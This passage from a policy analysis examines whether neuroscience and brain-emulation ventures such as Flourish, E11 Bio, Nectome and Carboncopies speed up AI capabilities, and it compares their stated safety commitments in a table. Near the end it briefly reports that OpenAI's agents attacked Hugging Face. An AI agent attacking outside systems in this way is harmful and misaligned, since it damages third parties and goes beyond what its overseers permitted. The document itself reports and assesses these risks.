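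The company is building its own neuroscience laboratory, which it plans to equip with electron microscopes. SiliconANGLE reports that one focus will be cortical columns, groups of neurons that many scientists think play a key part in processing information. Its planned products are:

- A model that can keep learning after its release, available on consumer devices.
- A processor able to run that model, which Flourish is discussing with a chipmaker.
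- A system for managing an AI model's memory, to reduce the data needed for training.

Flourish's larger goal, according to citybiz, is Cortex AI, a system meant to match the human brain's computing capacity, learning efficiency and power budget. The company reportedly expects a breakthrough within five years.

Flourish's approach raises nearly all the concerns in the spillover argument. Columns are the obvious candidate for a part of the cortex that AI developers could enlarge and train. Flourish is also starting with the part of the brain that Byrnes wants scientists to study last. A model that keeps learning would also need something like the brain's update rules. Since Flourish doesn't intend to produce an emulated person, its work cannot bring the one benefit that might justify the risk.

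### How Flourish's founders would answer

Reardon's public argument is that current AI wastes energy and data. He wants an artificial brain that runs on 50 watts or less. A human brain uses about 20 watts, and a single chip in an AI training cluster uses around 600. He also thinks something is fundamentally wrong with a machine that has to read every book ever written 20 times to learn English, when a baby needs a couple of hundred thousand utterances.

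The Next Web's *The man who built Internet Explorer wants to teach AI to think* explains how neuroscience might help AI use less computation. Most neurons aren't connected to most others, and each fires only when its input passes a threshold, whereas today's leading AI models do calculations on every input at every step. Flourish wants to write software that saves computation in the ways the brain does and could run on both existing and future chips.

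The benefits could be large. The Next Web reports that data centres and related infrastructure used about 460 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2022, and cites a forecast that this would nearly double by the end of 2026. A device that learned from its owner without sending everything to a data centre could also be better for privacy.

But efficiency makes dangerous systems cheaper to run as well as useful ones. If Flourish succeeded, 100 megawatts could power two million of its 50-watt systems. The same power would run about seven human emulations at the 2026 memo's central estimate of 20,000 chips each, assuming each chip drew 700 watts. A government trying to limit advanced AI could look for large data centres, but would have much more trouble finding a 50-watt device that needed little data.

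Continuous learning creates a different problem, because developers usually test a model before release and assume that the released version will keep behaving much like the one they tested. A model that kept learning on a million devices would become a million different models, and some owners would teach theirs behavior that the developers had tried to prevent. Flourish might find ways to limit what its models learn, but it has not described any publicly.

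Flourish has not publicly given a safety reason for its work or set out safety rules for it. Neither SiliconANGLE nor The Next Web reports that the company has said anything about AI safety. Journalists may have left such statements out, and a company that emerged in June may still be writing its policies.

The strongest argument in the founders' defence may be that Flourish is likely to fail. It had no product while it was raising money, and citybiz, citing *Wired*, reports that Reardon and Williams do not really know how to build a system that matches the brain. At the 2026 memo's central rate, Flourish's $500 million would bring AGI forward by only about four days. But that rate is an average for neuroscience spending, and Flourish is looking directly for algorithms that AI can use. If its money were ten times as effective, it would bring AGI forward by about 40 days. A single discovery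 could have a much larger effect, though the whole programme could also have none.

Flourish is also evidence against one reply to the spillover argument, that AI companies have no interest in brain research. One of its main investors is GV, the venture arm of Google's parent company, Alphabet. The investment shows that people close to a leading AI developer think discoveries like Flourish's are worth paying for, though it doesn't give Google the right to use them.

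### E11 Bio, Nectome and Carboncopies

E11 Bio is a non-profit that makes tools for mapping brains. Its job advertisement *Machine Learning Scientist* (2026) gives the company's long-term mission as making connectomics affordable for mammals, "first for mice and eventually for humans". E11's method, PRISM, uses genes to label individual cells with distinctive combinations of molecules, swells the tissue, and uses software to reconstruct the neurons from images. E11 expects this to cut the cost of connectomics a hundredfold. If the same saving applied to the $1,000 that Schons estimates for proofreading a rodent neuron, the cost would fall to $10, about the cost per neuron needed for a billion-dollar mouse connectome. A billion-dollar human connectome would need another thousandfold reduction.

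The advertisement says PRISM could transform neuroscience, treatments for brain disorders and "neuro-inspired computing". It doesn't mention AI safety, which was the main argument when Payne, who heads E11, and Marblestone put a plan to map five mammal brains to Congress. Payne may well have both motives, since a company has no reason to list them all when it hires an engineer. Still, cheaper maps would help Flourish look for a cortical algorithm as much as they would help alignment researchers look for circuits behind kindness. E11 has not publicly said whether it would withhold any map or tool for that reason.

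Nectome deals with the narrower danger of harm to the person whose brain it preserves. It has also let evidence limit its work more than Eon or Flourish have. After the rat experiments, Song shortened her time limit for starting preservation. She also submitted one preserved brain to an outside check. The shorter limit protects the quality of Nectome's product as well as its customers, but a private group did change a decision because of a risk to the person scanned. The limit does not address what might happen to that person if they were later run as software.

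Carboncopies is doing some of the work that companies have left undone. It is developing an ethics framework for whole-brain emulation and runs a journal club on consciousness and subjective experience. An outside framework could be more credible than one a company writes for itself, but Carboncopies exists to promote emulation and cannot make companies follow its advice.

### Good intentions and binding rules

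In the table, a dash means that no public statement or action on the point is known.

| Group | What it says it is for | AI safety as a reason | Dangers it has addressed | Who deals with them | Decision changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eon Systems | Treating disease, finding intelligence algorithms, uploading | Yes | Suffering; fidelity of copies | Advisers, with no known veto | – |
| Flourish | Efficient AI that keeps learning | – | – | – | – |
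| E11 Bio | Cheaper maps of mammal brains | In its head's proposal to Congress | – | – | – |
| Nectome | Preserving people's brains | – | Harm to the person scanned | Its own scientists, with one outside check | Cut its time limit after rat experiments |
| Carboncopies | Promoting and validating emulation | Topic of its 2019 workshop | Spillover; one person seizing power | Project on an ethics framework | – |

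Leading AI laboratories have gone further by publishing frameworks that tie specific safeguards to specific levels of capability. In 2026, Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development whenever it lacked adequate safeguards, as Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). OpenAI, however, paused some of its training for two weeks after its agents attacked Hugging Face, according to Axios's *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). Neither Eon nor Flourish has reported a comparable decision.

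The emulation companies could fairly reply that their products are much weaker. A virtual fly cannot hack a computer, and a framework with levels for superhuman emulations would be out of proportion for a company with 13 employees. That is a good reason to keep the rules short. Eon could state on one page which findings it would withhold from AI developers, who outside the company would have to approve its first emulated mammal, and what evidence it would need before scanning a person. Flourish has enough money to pay for independent tests of any model that keeps learning after release.

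A safety motive can also make such rules harder to write. The draft home page calls Eon's approach "the only credible path to aligned superintelligence". Somebody who believed that would see every pause as a danger to humanity, and would find it very hard to name in advance a result that should make the company stop. Eon's investors are unlikely to insist on a stopping condition, because at least one of them sees faster AI as part of what it is paying for. The rules would therefore probably have to come from a government, customers, or founders willing to bind themselves before they know their results.
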